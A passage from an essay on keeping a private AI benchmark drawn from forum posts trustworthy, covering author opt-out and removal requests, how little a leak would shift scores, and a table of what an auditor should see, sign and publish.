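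None of these proofs hides the post from the company, which has to process the post to answer it. A tester who mainly wants secrecy needs an enclave or a model she can run herself, while proofs are more useful to an auditor who doubts that a company tested the model it sells. Neither enclaves nor proofs can show whether anyone had permission to use the piano story.

### Letting authors check whether they are included

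People who post on a forum should be able to find out whether their posts are in a private test set. But a web page where anyone could enter a link and get a yes or no would expose the whole set. At ten requests per second, a program could check two million posts in a little over two days. Limiting each visitor's requests would only slow this down, because an attacker can use many IP addresses.

The tester can avoid this by answering only messages from the account used to write the post, as with removal requests. A developer who wanted the full list would then need the help of nearly every author.

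This still leaks a little. If 2% of the authors ask, and all of them tell a developer that the answer was yes, the developer learns 40 of 2,000 items. Even if its model went from failing all 40 to passing all 40, its score would change by only 2 points. If an author objects, their post is removed and can't affect later scores.

Some authors used throwaway accounts and may have lost the password. The tester could remove their posts on request without confirming that they were in the set, replying that if the set did contain the post, it no longer does. She should make these removals in batches, because a drop in the published count from 2,000 to 1,999 the day after a single request would reveal that the post had been there. A stranger could also abuse this process by asking her to remove thousands of posts, so a person should review the requests. When the reviewer is unsure, removing the post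 is usually right, since one post hardly affects the score.

The sister needs this second route too, because she has no forum account to write from. She could describe the quarrel to the auditor, who would search the test set for posts about it.

People who ask whether their post is in the test set also need reason to trust the answer. With a hash tree, the tester can prove that a post is in the set, but an ordinary tree offers no short proof that a post is absent. Someone who is told "no" has to rely on the auditor, who should therefore run the check or at least test it with posts known to be in the set. People who never hear about the test won't know to ask, so the tester still needs to post a public notice on the forum.

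### What the auditor should see, sign and publish

An audit lets another stranger read people's stories, so it should take place on the tester's own computers, under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor needs the records of how the test set was put together as much as the posts.

| Question | The auditor sees | The auditor signs that | The public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the set changed? | The sampled items, their random values and the codes that link them to the root | The sample matches the root published before testing | The root, its date, the version and the number of items |
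| Did the tester have permission? | Reddit's approval, the ethics decision and the list of individual posts | The sample contained a stated number of failures, as defined beforehand | The definition, the number of failures and the highest rate consistent with it |
| Are the labels right? | The sampled threads and the rule for choosing labels | The rule gives the recorded label in a stated share of cases | That share |
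| Are the scores right? | Every item's mark, a sample of the answers and a log of all test runs | The marks add up to the published score | The score, the exact model and how many versions the developer tried |
| Who has access? | Contracts, funding agreements and server logs | The access list matches these records | The full list, including funders and owners |
| Can authors get out? | Requests and the tester's replies | The tester handled them on time | The number of requests and removals |

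The labels in the sample need checking soon after collection, because votes change and threads disappear. To check the scores, the auditor should also rerun a few items if the model is still available, because invented marks can still add up correctly.

The signed statement should give the date, the sample size, who paid for the audit, and anything the auditor asked for but did not get. If a contract forbids the tester from disclosing a funder or a company with access to the test set, as Epoch's did for a time, the auditor should refuse to sign the statement until the contract allows disclosure.
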